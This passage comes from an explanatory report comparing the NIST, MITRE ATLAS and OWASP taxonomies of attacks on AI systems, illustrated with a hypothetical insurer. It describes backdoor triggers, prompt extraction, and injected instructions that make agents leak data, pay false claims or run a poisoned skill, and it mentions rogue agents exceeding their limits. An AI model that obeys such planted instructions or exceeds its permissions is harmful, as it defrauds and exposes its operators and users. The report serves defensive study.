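In the integrity branch, *targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers to a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, whereas a backdoor changes its answers to any input that contains the trigger. *Misaligned outputs* are answers that serve the attacker, such as a false summary of a document or a recommendation for a fraudulent product.

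The privacy branch is the most varied. In *reconstruction*, an attacker recovers training records or their features. *Property inference* reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of the insurer's past claims that were fraudulent. *Data extraction* gets a generative model to output private text that it memorised in training or received in its prompt. In some experiments, models revealed information such as email addresses more than 8% of the time, though they sometimes attributed it to the wrong person.

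*Prompt extraction* means stealing the system prompt. In some tests, researchers recovered more than 60% of prompts with a small set of fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation. *Compromising connected resources* means leaking data from something the model can access, as when an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker. *Leaking information from user interactions* means getting the model to persuade the user to reveal something. In one demonstration, injected instructions made a chatbot coax users into giving their names and then pass them on.

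"Privacy" may be too broad a heading for both membership inference and model extraction. Membership inference harms the people whose records are in the training data, while model extraction harms the company that owns the model. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model's outputs can reveal about any one record, protects against membership inference but not against model extraction.

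The index also has errors and omissions. The text uses two numbers that the index omits, .016 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and .017 for injected instructions to carry out a time-consuming task. The index lists "Training data attacks" under privacy, but the text uses its number for training-time attacks in general, including poisoning. Model extraction is missing from the generative list, though the text describes extraction from commercial language models. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the first page of the index and said it would address it in a future update, according to its page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues. Anyone using the index as a checklist will also need the text.

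### What happens when the aim comes first

Many attack methods can serve several aims, and NIST numbers these methods in two ways. Model poisoning has three numbers: .011 when it damages availability, .026 when it damages integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. Prompt injection has one number, .018, which appears in four branches of the generative AI taxonomy.

Model poisoning is worth separating by aim because the aim affects how much control an attacker needs and how easily the damage is detected. This is easiest to see in *federated learning*. Suppose several insurers want to train a shared fraud detector without pooling their customers' records. Each insurer trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker usually has to control a large share of the participants to make the shared model useless, but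 a compromised participant can make it wrong about a few chosen claims by replacing or exaggerating its own update. Routine accuracy tests usually reveal general damage but may miss a few wrong answers. The insurers therefore need to plan for both kinds of attack.

The same argument applies to prompt injection. Leaking a customer's file and stalling the assistant are very different problems, but both are numbered .018. The first digits don't distinguish them, because .018 looks like an availability number wherever it appears. If ten incident reports cite .018, a reader can't tell how many involved a leak. Conversely, someone counting model poisoning cases has to add up three numbers. Teams that use the index for incident records should write down the branch as well as the number.

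Sorting by aim also assumes that someone knows the aim, which is harder to establish after a real attack than in a research paper, where the researchers choose it. An attack can also have more than one aim. The attack on the chatbot that coaxed users into giving their names made it act against its owner's wishes in order to leak information, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks. They also note that model extraction is often only a step towards another attack. In practice, the objective is the immediate damage, which may differ from what the attacker ultimately wants.

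### One attack through every dimension

Backdoor poisoning shows how the dimensions combine. Suppose forgers want the insurer's classifier to accept any receipt with a small blue star in the corner. The system is predictive, and the objective is an integrity violation, since the classifier still works normally for everyone else.

The gang begins the attack in training, when it gets the classifier to associate the star with genuine receipts, and completes it in deployment, when it submits a forgery with a star on it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Attackers can control testing data with everyday objects. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face-recognition systems, and the gang needs only a blue pen to draw its star.

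The other dimensions depend on who plants the backdoor. NIST doesn't assign backdoors a fixed level of attacker knowledge, so the third column below is an estimate for this example.

| Who plants it, and how | Capability used in training | Knowledge | Closest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bribed labelling contractor adds stars to forged receipts and labels them genuine | Training-data control, including labels | Almost none about the model | Backdoor poisoning (.023) |
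| Customers send many genuine receipts with stars, which the contractor labels correctly | Training-data control under a label limit | Only that the insurer trains on customers' receipts | Clean-label backdoor (.021) |
| An employee of the cloud provider alters the training program | Source-code control | Up to white-box | Backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| The supplier of a pre-trained image model changes its weights | Model control | Grey-box: the supplier knows its own model but not the insurer's later training | Model poisoning (.026 or .051) |

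The customers' method usually requires more poisoned examples than the contractor's, because they cannot attach false labels.

All four versions do the same harm, but the table shows why the attacker's capabilities are still worth recording. The insurer would check its contractor's work in one case and its supplier's model in another. However, an investigator who finds forged receipts with blue stars can't choose the right number without knowing how the backdoor got in.

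In a language model, the trigger could be a word or phrase. An attacker might use it to make the model summarise certain documents wrongly, which is an integrity violation. Researchers have also planted a trigger that works as a universal jailbreak, which lets anyone who includes it get harmful answers. This use is misuse, but the index lists generative backdoors only under integrity and privacy.

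### The 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a public draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them, and adds an index of these attacks alongside the general one. It keeps the overall hierarchy of learning methods, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to its NIST page, the draft is by Vassilev and colleagues, five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition. Until NIST finalises the draft, the 2025 edition is the one to cite.

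The new focus fills a gap. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, which describes security research on them as still in its early stages, and its index doesn't classify harmful actions well. Suppose hidden text in an email makes the insurer's assistant pay a false claim. The index lists the method as indirect prompt injection (.015), but the closest entry for the result is misaligned outputs (.027), which covers everything from a misleading summary to a hijacked agent. The entry called "Compromising connected resources" concerns leaked data, so it doesn't fit the payment either. A separate index for agents could distinguish harmful actions like this payment from misleading text.

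The draft uses "SI" where earlier editions use "AI", following the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's reasoning that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

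MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI as covering the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI and doesn't require agencies to revise older documents, so the 2025 edition can keep its wording. The new term could still mislead readers, since "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still used "AI" in early December. Anyone searching for NIST's work on the subject should try both terms.

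### NIST's separate documents on controls

The taxonomy discusses defences attack by attack, but deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide which risks to accept. NIST is developing other documents to help organisations manage those risks and choose controls.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596), a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. The framework is a general list of outcomes that an organisation's security work should achieve. The profile covers both managing the security risks of AI systems and using AI to improve security. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026.

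One question in the revision was whether to rate outcomes by priority. In a discussion paper for an April 2026 working session, NIST (2026) considered adding a fourth level to the ratings or replacing them with a measure of how much AI changes each task. It preferred to drop the ratings and keep the explanations and references. That would avoid giving every organisation the same priorities, but the insurer would have to decide for itself what to do first. NIST (2026) was still holding working sessions on the Profile in May.

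The control overlays are closer to the taxonomy. An overlay adapts a general set of security controls to one kind of system. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST would base the AI overlays on SP 800-53, its main catalogue of controls, and would also draw on the 2025 taxonomy. This could help the insurer match an attack in the index to specific controls. NIST's original concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By January 2026 the list had changed to agents, language models, prediction and classification, according to NIST slides (2026). The insurer's receipt classifier would come under classification, while its claims assistant would need the overlays for both language models and agents.

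## How MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what attackers do

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) divides an attack into steps and classifies each one by what the attacker did and why, whereas NIST's categories describe the attack as a whole. Someone investigating a false payment at the travel insurer sees the steps first (an email, a document lookup, a payment request) and has to work out the attacker's aim from them.

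### The case for copying ATT&CK

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations. In its announcement, Microsoft reported that 25 of 28 surveyed businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The analysts who watch company networks for intruders generally saw attacks on these systems as a future problem.

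Microsoft and MITRE wrote the new matrix for these analysts. Many already used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, so the two organisations gave the matrix the same layout so that analysts wouldn't have to learn a second framework.

The shared format also lets analysts reuse their software. MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for threat information. MITRE's code repositories show that the ATLAS Navigator, a web tool for browsing and annotating the matrix, is a modified copy of the ATT&CK Navigator. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) report in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that they combined the ATLAS and ATT&CK data for use in the ATLAS Navigator. The insurer's analysts could therefore mark on one chart which network intrusions they can detect and which attacks on the claims assistant they would miss.

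A single chart is useful because real attackers, Microsoft found, use phishing and move through company networks as well as attacking models. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's own testers targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. NIST's index would list the extraction under privacy and the evasion under integrity. ATLAS keeps both in one record, in order, so a reader can see that the extraction made the evasion possible.

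ATLAS also includes attacks that don't affect a model's behaviour. Colter and colleagues describe ShadowRay, in which unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing permission check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. Security scans had missed the problem because people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature. The attackers stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. Under NIST's taxonomy, this case would fall under general cybersecurity, but a company that runs AI systems would want to know about it.

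### Tactics, techniques and the other parts

A *tactic* is the attacker's immediate goal, a *technique* is a method of reaching it, and a *sub-technique* is a variant of that method. For example, Execution is a tactic, prompt injection is one of its techniques, and direct and indirect prompt injection are sub-techniques. Each technique has a stable number that other documents can cite.

ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, and the two marked with an asterisk below are its own.

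| Tactic | Immediate goal | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Reading job adverts to find out which models the insurer uses |
| Resource Development | Prepare tools, data or servers | Registering a web address that resembles the insurer's |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Emailing a claim that contains hidden instructions |
| AI Model Access* | Gain some level of access to the model | Submitting receipts to the classifier, or obtaining its weights |
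| Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | Getting the assistant to follow the hidden instructions |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Planting a false note in the assistant's memory |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain greater permissions | Using the payment tool through the assistant |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection or safeguards | Wording the email to get past a filter |
| Credential Access | Steal passwords and keys | Finding a key in the assistant's settings |
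| Discovery | Map the system from inside | Asking the assistant which tools it has |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | Going from an employee's laptop to the training server |
| Collection | Gather useful data | Having the assistant fetch other customers' claims |
| AI Attack Staging* | Prepare an attack on the model | Testing forged receipts on a copy of the classifier |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Sending a hijacked assistant new orders |
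| Exfiltration | Take data out | Having the assistant email those claims to a stranger |
| Impact | Disrupt, damage or misuse the system | Getting a false claim paid |

The two additional tactics cover steps that an ordinary break-in doesn't have. An attacker's level of access to a model limits what they can try, and they can often prepare an attack on their own computer, where the insurer can't observe them.

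The same action can belong to different ATLAS tactics. If an attacker makes an agent use a tool, this may count as exfiltration when the tool sends data out and as impact when it deletes files. Analysts therefore still have to judge the attacker's purpose, as they do with NIST's objectives. The purpose of a single step is usually easier to judge than that of a whole attack, because the step's result is already in the logs.

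ATLAS's *mitigations* include an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets and other components in a product. MITRE links each mitigation to specific techniques, so the insurer can look up defences for the attack step that worries it most.

*Case studies* show how attackers combined techniques in a particular attack. According to Practical DevSecOps' *MITRE ATLAS Framework Guide*, a case study is labeled "Incident" if the attack was observed in the wild and "Exercise" if it was research or a test. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems. This is true of ShadowRay but could mislead readers about the exercises, where nobody intended harm.

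### How strong the evidence is

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique in a field called "technique maturity". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise by a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it).
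- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

If a university team fooled a receipt classifier that it had trained itself, the technique would count as feasible. It would become demonstrated if testers hired by the insurer fooled the live classifier, and realized if a forger did so to get paid. In a similar ATLAS case study, attackers caused losses of more than $77 million by targeting a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system, according to a MITRE fact sheet (2023).

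The website can filter the matrix by maturity, which helps a team that has time to deal with only a few techniques. But the levels reflect the strongest evidence for a technique and are a poor guide to how often attackers use it. A technique counts as realized after one criminal uses it once, but stays at the middle level if researchers demonstrate it every month and no attacker uses it. MITRE has itself used maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", which seems to be more than the levels can support. The insurer should also consider whether a technique would work on its own systems, since an attack on email assistants that has only been demonstrated may matter more to it than a realized attack on facial recognition.

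### Growth since 2021

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021. MITRE's launch notes (2021) list 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The number of tactics has hardly changed since, but the number of techniques has more than tripled.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
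| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May 2026, the tactic and technique counts come from MITRE's data file (MITRE, 2026), the case study count from CyberDefenders, and the mitigation count from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). EC-Council, which trains security professionals, published its figures in August and counted 170 "techniques", a higher total because it includes sub-techniques.

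*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so any count of its entries should state the release it came from. MITRE also renames techniques, so an incident report from early 2025 may use "LLM Plugin Compromise" for what is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

Some of the rapid growth reflects how much effort people put into recording attacks, so attackers didn't necessarily invent 35 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project in which MITRE worked with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase to expand the catalogue. The project contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE also depends on what organisations are willing to disclose, and in September 2024 it opened a website where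 trusted contributors can share anonymised incident reports.

### New techniques for agents

Much of the recent work concerns agents. In autumn 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The additions came from Zenity's open-source list of attacks and cover several parts of an attack.

Some ATLAS entries describe how attackers may try to find out what data an agent can read, which tools it can use and what activates it. At the insurer, an attacker would learn that any incoming email activates the claims assistant and that the assistant can make payments.

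Other attacks make lasting changes. An attacker can poison a single chat thread, or poison an agent's memory so that false information carries over into later conversations. Changing a configuration file can have a wider effect, because every agent that shares the file picks up the change.

The remaining techniques are ways to steal credentials and data. Passwords sometimes end up in internal documents, and an agent that searches those documents can retrieve them for an attacker. An agent's settings may also contain keys to other services. The attacker can get data out by having the agent include it in a normal-looking action, such as sending an email or updating a customer's record. A filter that blocks suspicious file transfers might let these actions through because they are part of the agent's job.

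These entries are more specific about agents than NIST's 2025 index is. Zenity has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such attacks, but it isn't the only source of evidence. By February 2026, MITRE had rated the use of agents' tools to exfiltrate data as "realized".

### Following an attack step by step

MITRE made early use of the new techniques with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a report on four cases from the previous two and a half weeks. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and could access the passwords and keys stored behind them. In another, a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the user's computer. In a third, researchers used instructions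 on a web page to turn the agent into a tool an attacker could control remotely.

In the remaining case, a researcher hid a malicious instruction in a *skill*, an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a particular job. The researcher published the skill on ClawdHub, where OpenClaw's users share skills. Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* sets out ATLAS's record of the case in 11 steps. In this record, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the skill, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenClaw. The last column below is an estimate based on the steps.

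| Steps | Tactic | What happened | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Resource Development | The researcher set up a server and a lookalike web address, wrote the hidden instruction and published the skill | ClawdHub, after publication |
| 5 | Defense Evasion | The researcher used a script to inflate the skill's download count | ClawdHub |
| 6 | Initial Access | Users downloaded the skill | The user or their employer |
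| 7–8 | Execution | A user's question activated the skill, and the agent read the hidden instruction | The employer, if it logs what agents read |
| 9 | Defense Evasion | The agent asked to run a command that contacted the lookalike address, and the user agreed | The user |
| 10 | Privilege Escalation | The agent ran the command with its own tool | The employer |
| 11 | Impact | The agent contacted the researcher's server, which did no damage | The employer's network team |

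This would count as a supply-chain attack under a scheme based on stages and as prompt injection in NIST's index. Both labels are correct, but the insurer couldn't learn from either when it could have stopped the attack. Five of the 11 steps happened before any user did anything, so the insurer could not have detected the attack by monitoring its own network until someone downloaded the skill. Even then, a careful employee would have struggled to inspect the skill, because ClawdHub didn't display all of a skill's files.

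The sequence also shows which defences failed. The skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, according to MITRE, but the researcher had manipulated the number, so popularity was a poor reason to trust the skill. More importantly, the agent asked for permission, and the user approved because the address looked like ClawdHub's own. Human approval therefore didn't help here, though it would look like a sensible defence against prompt injection on a checklist. A list of addresses the agent may contact would probably have worked better at step 9, since it would not have included the lookalike.

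Knowing the order of the steps also helps after an attack. If the insurer found this skill on one laptop, its analysts could search the network logs for connections to the lookalike address to find out who else had reached the final step.

The matrix runs roughly from early goals to late ones, but this attack reached Defense Evasion before Initial Access and again after Execution, so the layout is a poor guide to what will happen next. The labels also involve judgement. ATLAS's record classes the prompt injection as direct, but in NIST's terms it would be indirect because the instruction came from a file that the model read.

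Comparing several attack sequences can reveal steps that many attacks share. MITRE combined the four OpenClaw cases in one graph, and *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the shared steps "chokepoint techniques". These included direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. A defence at one of these steps could stop several attacks.

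Four cases is a small sample, and all of them were the work of researchers, so real attackers might prefer other methods. MITRE's table also lists the mitigations for changing an agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation", so in that case the graph showed where a defence would be useful before MITRE could recommend one. The report says it found seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, yet it describes all the techniques as already demonstrated or realized elsewhere, so they were probably new to ATLAS but not to attackers.

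Some evidence from ordinary networks suggests that sequences matter more than individual techniques. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion article by a director at a security-data company, discusses Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. A state-sponsored espionage campaign in that study used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers, but got the maximum risk score of 100. The article argues that looking up a network's accounts means little by itself, because administrators do it every day, but becomes suspicious if someone then steals a password, moves to another machine and gathers files, all in a short time. According to IT-Online, the study also found that the stage of an attack at which someone used AI often separated the high-risk attackers from the rest.

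### Where ATLAS and ATT&CK meet

Originally, ATT&CK covered computers, networks and accounts, and ATLAS covered attacks on AI. CyberDefenders explains that the tactics ATLAS borrows from ATT&CK refer back to their ATT&CK numbers, so an analyst can follow an intruder from a phishing email to the model in one record. In 2024 Colter and colleagues promised that ATLAS would "update in kind" whenever ATT&CK released a new version.

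MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April confirms that ATT&CK version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic as planned on 28 April. Techniques for hiding are now under Stealth, and techniques for weakening security tools are under Defense Impairment. ATLAS's release of 27 May still listed Defense Evasion, so the two catalogues no longer matched.

This causes problems for anyone who uses both. The security company SCYTHE notes that Stealth has kept Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment has a new one. Software that matches tactics by number could therefore treat everything in ATLAS's Defense Evasion category as Stealth. That would be right for the lookalike address in the skill case, which made the request look harmless, but wrong for changing an agent's configuration to turn off its security features, which belongs under Defense Impairment. Until the catalogues match again,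 analysts have to sort ATLAS's Defense Evasion techniques between the two new tactics themselves.

The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK has also shifted because ATT&CK has begun to add techniques that involve AI. According to Hermes Codex's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Analysis*, version 19 introduced Query Public AI Services, which covers attackers who ask public language models for information about their targets. The technique fits ATT&CK's original scope because it uses AI to support an attack.

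ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, went further. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October mentions "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The security journalist 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that the new entries include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents. ATLAS already had techniques for both.

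The overlap probably helps companies whose analysts use only ATT&CK, since they will now find prompt injection in a catalogue they already check. But it makes attacks harder to count, because two teams could record the same attack on the insurer's assistant under different technique numbers. ATLAS is still the better choice when the attacker's method depends on how a model learns or makes predictions, as in poisoning the receipt classifier's training data or testing forgeries on a copy of it. For a hijacked assistant, the insurer would do best to record both numbers and the version of each catalogue.

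## How OWASP ranks risks and catalogues controls

MITRE rates the evidence for each ATLAS technique, but the travel insurer also has to decide which threats to tackle first and what to do about them. OWASP publishes ranked lists to help with the first decision and a catalogue of controls, the AI Exchange, to help with the second. Its three main lists cover machine learning in general, applications built on large language models (LLMs), and agents. The AI Exchange covers all three.

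### Why OWASP publishes both

Developers are more likely to read a short list. The insurer's engineers could discuss ten risks in one meeting and use the order to decide where to begin. OWASP (2026) reported more than 10,000 downloads of its latest LLM list in the first 48 hours, which shows wide interest but not whether readers changed their software.

Threats can drop off such a short list. Model theft was tenth on the LLM list in 2023, but the 2025 edition no longer lists it separately, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. Theft is still a concern for a company whose main asset is a model.

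OWASP's catalogue, the *AI Exchange*, leaves out much less than the LLM list. Few developers will read all 383 pages, but they can look up a threat and find its controls. The insurer's security manager could use the LLM list to get the engineers' attention and the Exchange to work out what to ask them for.

### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

This list is the closest fit for the insurer's receipt classifier. OWASP still describes it as a draft that changes frequently, and the project has OWASP's "Incubator" status, a label for projects at an early stage. Version 0.3 of the draft, from 2023, has these entries:

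| Number | Entry | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| ML01 | Input Manipulation Attack | A forger retouches a receipt |
| ML02 | Data Poisoning Attack | A bribed contractor labels forged receipts as genuine |
| ML03 | Model Inversion Attack | Someone reconstructs personal details from the classifier's answers |
| ML04 | Membership Inference Attack | Someone works out that a person's receipt was in the training data |
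| ML05 | Model Theft | A competitor obtains the classifier's weights |
| ML06 | AI Supply Chain Attacks | An engineer installs a tampered library |
| ML07 | Transfer Learning Attack | The insurer builds its classifier on a model that an attacker has prepared |
| ML08 | Model Skewing | Customers send false feedback that the insurer uses for retraining |
| ML09 | Output Integrity Attack | An intruder changes "fake" to "genuine" after the classifier has answered |
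| ML10 | Model Poisoning | An intruder changes the classifier's weights |

Several entries overlap. In OWASP's example of model skewing, a loan applicant feeds false records into a bank's training data, which is also data poisoning. A transfer learning attack can involve poisoned data, a tampered model or a bad supplier, so it could be listed under three other entries. The draft also wrongly defines membership inference as manipulating the training data, though its example describes someone checking whether a record was in that data.

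OWASP scores each entry on factors such as how easy the attack is and how easily a defender could detect it, but these scores don't explain the order. Data poisoning ranks second with an exploitability score of 3, while transfer learning ranks seventh with a 5. The "impact" column sometimes describes how much skill the attacker needs instead of how much damage follows. OWASP warns that the scores are only samples, each based on one scenario. The draft describes no vote or incident count behind the ranking, so the insurer should probably treat the list as an unranked checklist.

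### The Top 10 for LLM applications

The LLM list is better developed. It began in 2023. By the draft just before version 1.0, OWASP (2023) counted more than 440 project members, over 125 of them active contributors. The second edition is dated 2025, and OWASP (2026) published the third on 3 August 2026. The table gives the current entries and their earlier positions.

| 2026 entry | Example at the insurer | 2025 | 2023 |
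|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | The assistant follows instructions hidden in an email | 1 | 1 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | A reply reveals another customer's claim | 2 | 6 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The assistant can pay any amount without approval | 6 | 8 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | The downloaded language model comes from an impostor | 3 | 5 |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the replies used for fine-tuning | 4 | 3, as Training Data Poisoning |
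| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | One email sets off hours of costly computation | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service |
| LLM07 Misinformation | The assistant misreads a policy and rejects a valid claim | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | A customer gets the assistant to list its tools | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | None |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The search index returns a passage from someone else's file | 8 | None |
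| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | A reply contains code that runs in a claims handler's browser | 5 | 2, as Insecure Output Handling |

By the 2025 edition, many companies had come to use retrieval in their applications, which usually stores passages as lists of numbers called embeddings, so OWASP added an entry for weaknesses in that process. It also added one for leaked system prompts. F5's *AI Security* counts Misinformation as a third new entry, but that entry continues much of the 2023 entry on overreliance, which covered users trusting wrong answers. OWASP dropped the 2023 entries on insecure plugins and model theft, though Unbounded Consumption still covers stealing a model by querying it.

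In 2026 OWASP kept its ten categories but moved eight and widened several. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that hidden context now includes tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else the model can read but the user can't see. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. Knowing the name and format of the insurer's payment tool, for example, would help an attacker write a more precise injection.

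Unbounded Consumption now focuses on the difference between an attack's cost to the attacker and its cost to the victim. A short email could make a reasoning model run for a long time and call several paid services. Counting emails would not reveal this, so OWASP recommends limits on spending and on the amount of text a model processes.

Improper Output Handling now covers cases where a program automatically loads images or other material linked in a reply. An attacker could get the assistant to write an image address that contains a customer's policy number. When a mail program tries to load the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server, even if nobody clicks.

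Because of these changes, an entry number is ambiguous without its year. "LLM05" meant supply chain in 2023, improper output handling in 2025 and poisoning in 2026. The problem is likely to last, because OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, according to DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM top 10 vulnerabilities*.

### Where the ranks come from

The LLM ranking has always relied mainly on practitioners' judgement. While preparing the 2025 edition, the team surveyed application security professionals. Malware News reported that project lead Steve Wilson wanted to hear about new risks that might not yet appear in the team's data.

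For 2026, OWASP checked the vote against records of actual incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The team then built classifiers to read the records and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

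The vote and incident rankings differed most on two entries. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten if ranked by incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. It is seventh in the final list, two places higher than in 2025.

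A weighted average of ranks can't explain why prompt injection stayed first. Prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. According to Invicti, the vote and the data fully agree only on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that entry ranked second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something more precise than ranks, such as shares of votes and incidents, or adjusted for prompt injection's low count.

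OWASP attributes that low count to a "defence effect", in which security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the same argument could explain away a low count for any entry. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products, so people may not bother to report a weakness that all language models share. A classifier might also label an incident by its result. If an injected email made the insurer's assistant leak a file, the record could easily be filed under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

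The high count for misinformation also needs careful interpretation, because a database of AI harms is likely to contain many wrong answers that embarrassed a company or misled a customer, few of which required an attacker. But these errors matter more when an agent acts on them. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

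Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, distinguishes between what practitioners worry about, which the vote measures, and what has caused harm, which the incidents show. Neither the vote nor the incidents can be used to estimate how likely an attack is at a particular company or how much it would cost. For example, Excessive Agency should rank higher for an assistant that can pay claims than for one that can't.

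A risk can also fall in the ranking without becoming less dangerous. Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to tenth in the same edition that widened its scope, because other risks seemed more urgent. The ranks don't show how far apart two entries are, so third and fourth could be almost tied.

Some practitioners reject a ranking on principle. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that Excessive Agency is the wrong thing to fear because AI systems need more freedom to find and repair their own flaws. His argument may be reasonable for software that can undo its mistakes, but it is less convincing for the insurer's assistant, which may be unable to recover money it has paid to a forger.

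### The Top 10 for agentic applications

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents on 10 December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies worked on it for over a year, and an expert board reviewed it. OWASP labels it the 2026 edition, and its entry numbers begin with "ASI", for Agentic Security Initiative. The examples below follow Microsoft's short definitions of the first five entries.

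| Number | Entry | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An email makes the assistant try to pay a claim instead of assessing it |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The assistant uses its real payment tool to pay the same claim repeatedly |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker reads private files through the assistant's login |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The assistant connects to a malicious copy of a database tool |
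| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The assistant writes and runs a script that contains an attacker's command |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | A false note in the assistant's memory affects later claims |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message from a fraud-checking agent clears a false claim |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | Several agents act on one agent's mistake |
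| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A claims handler approves a payment because the assistant sounds confident |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its task and keeps approving claims outside its limits |

OWASP divides the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers models used as components of applications, and the agentic list covers models that act, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The insurer's assistant writes replies to customers and pays claims, so the insurer needs both lists.

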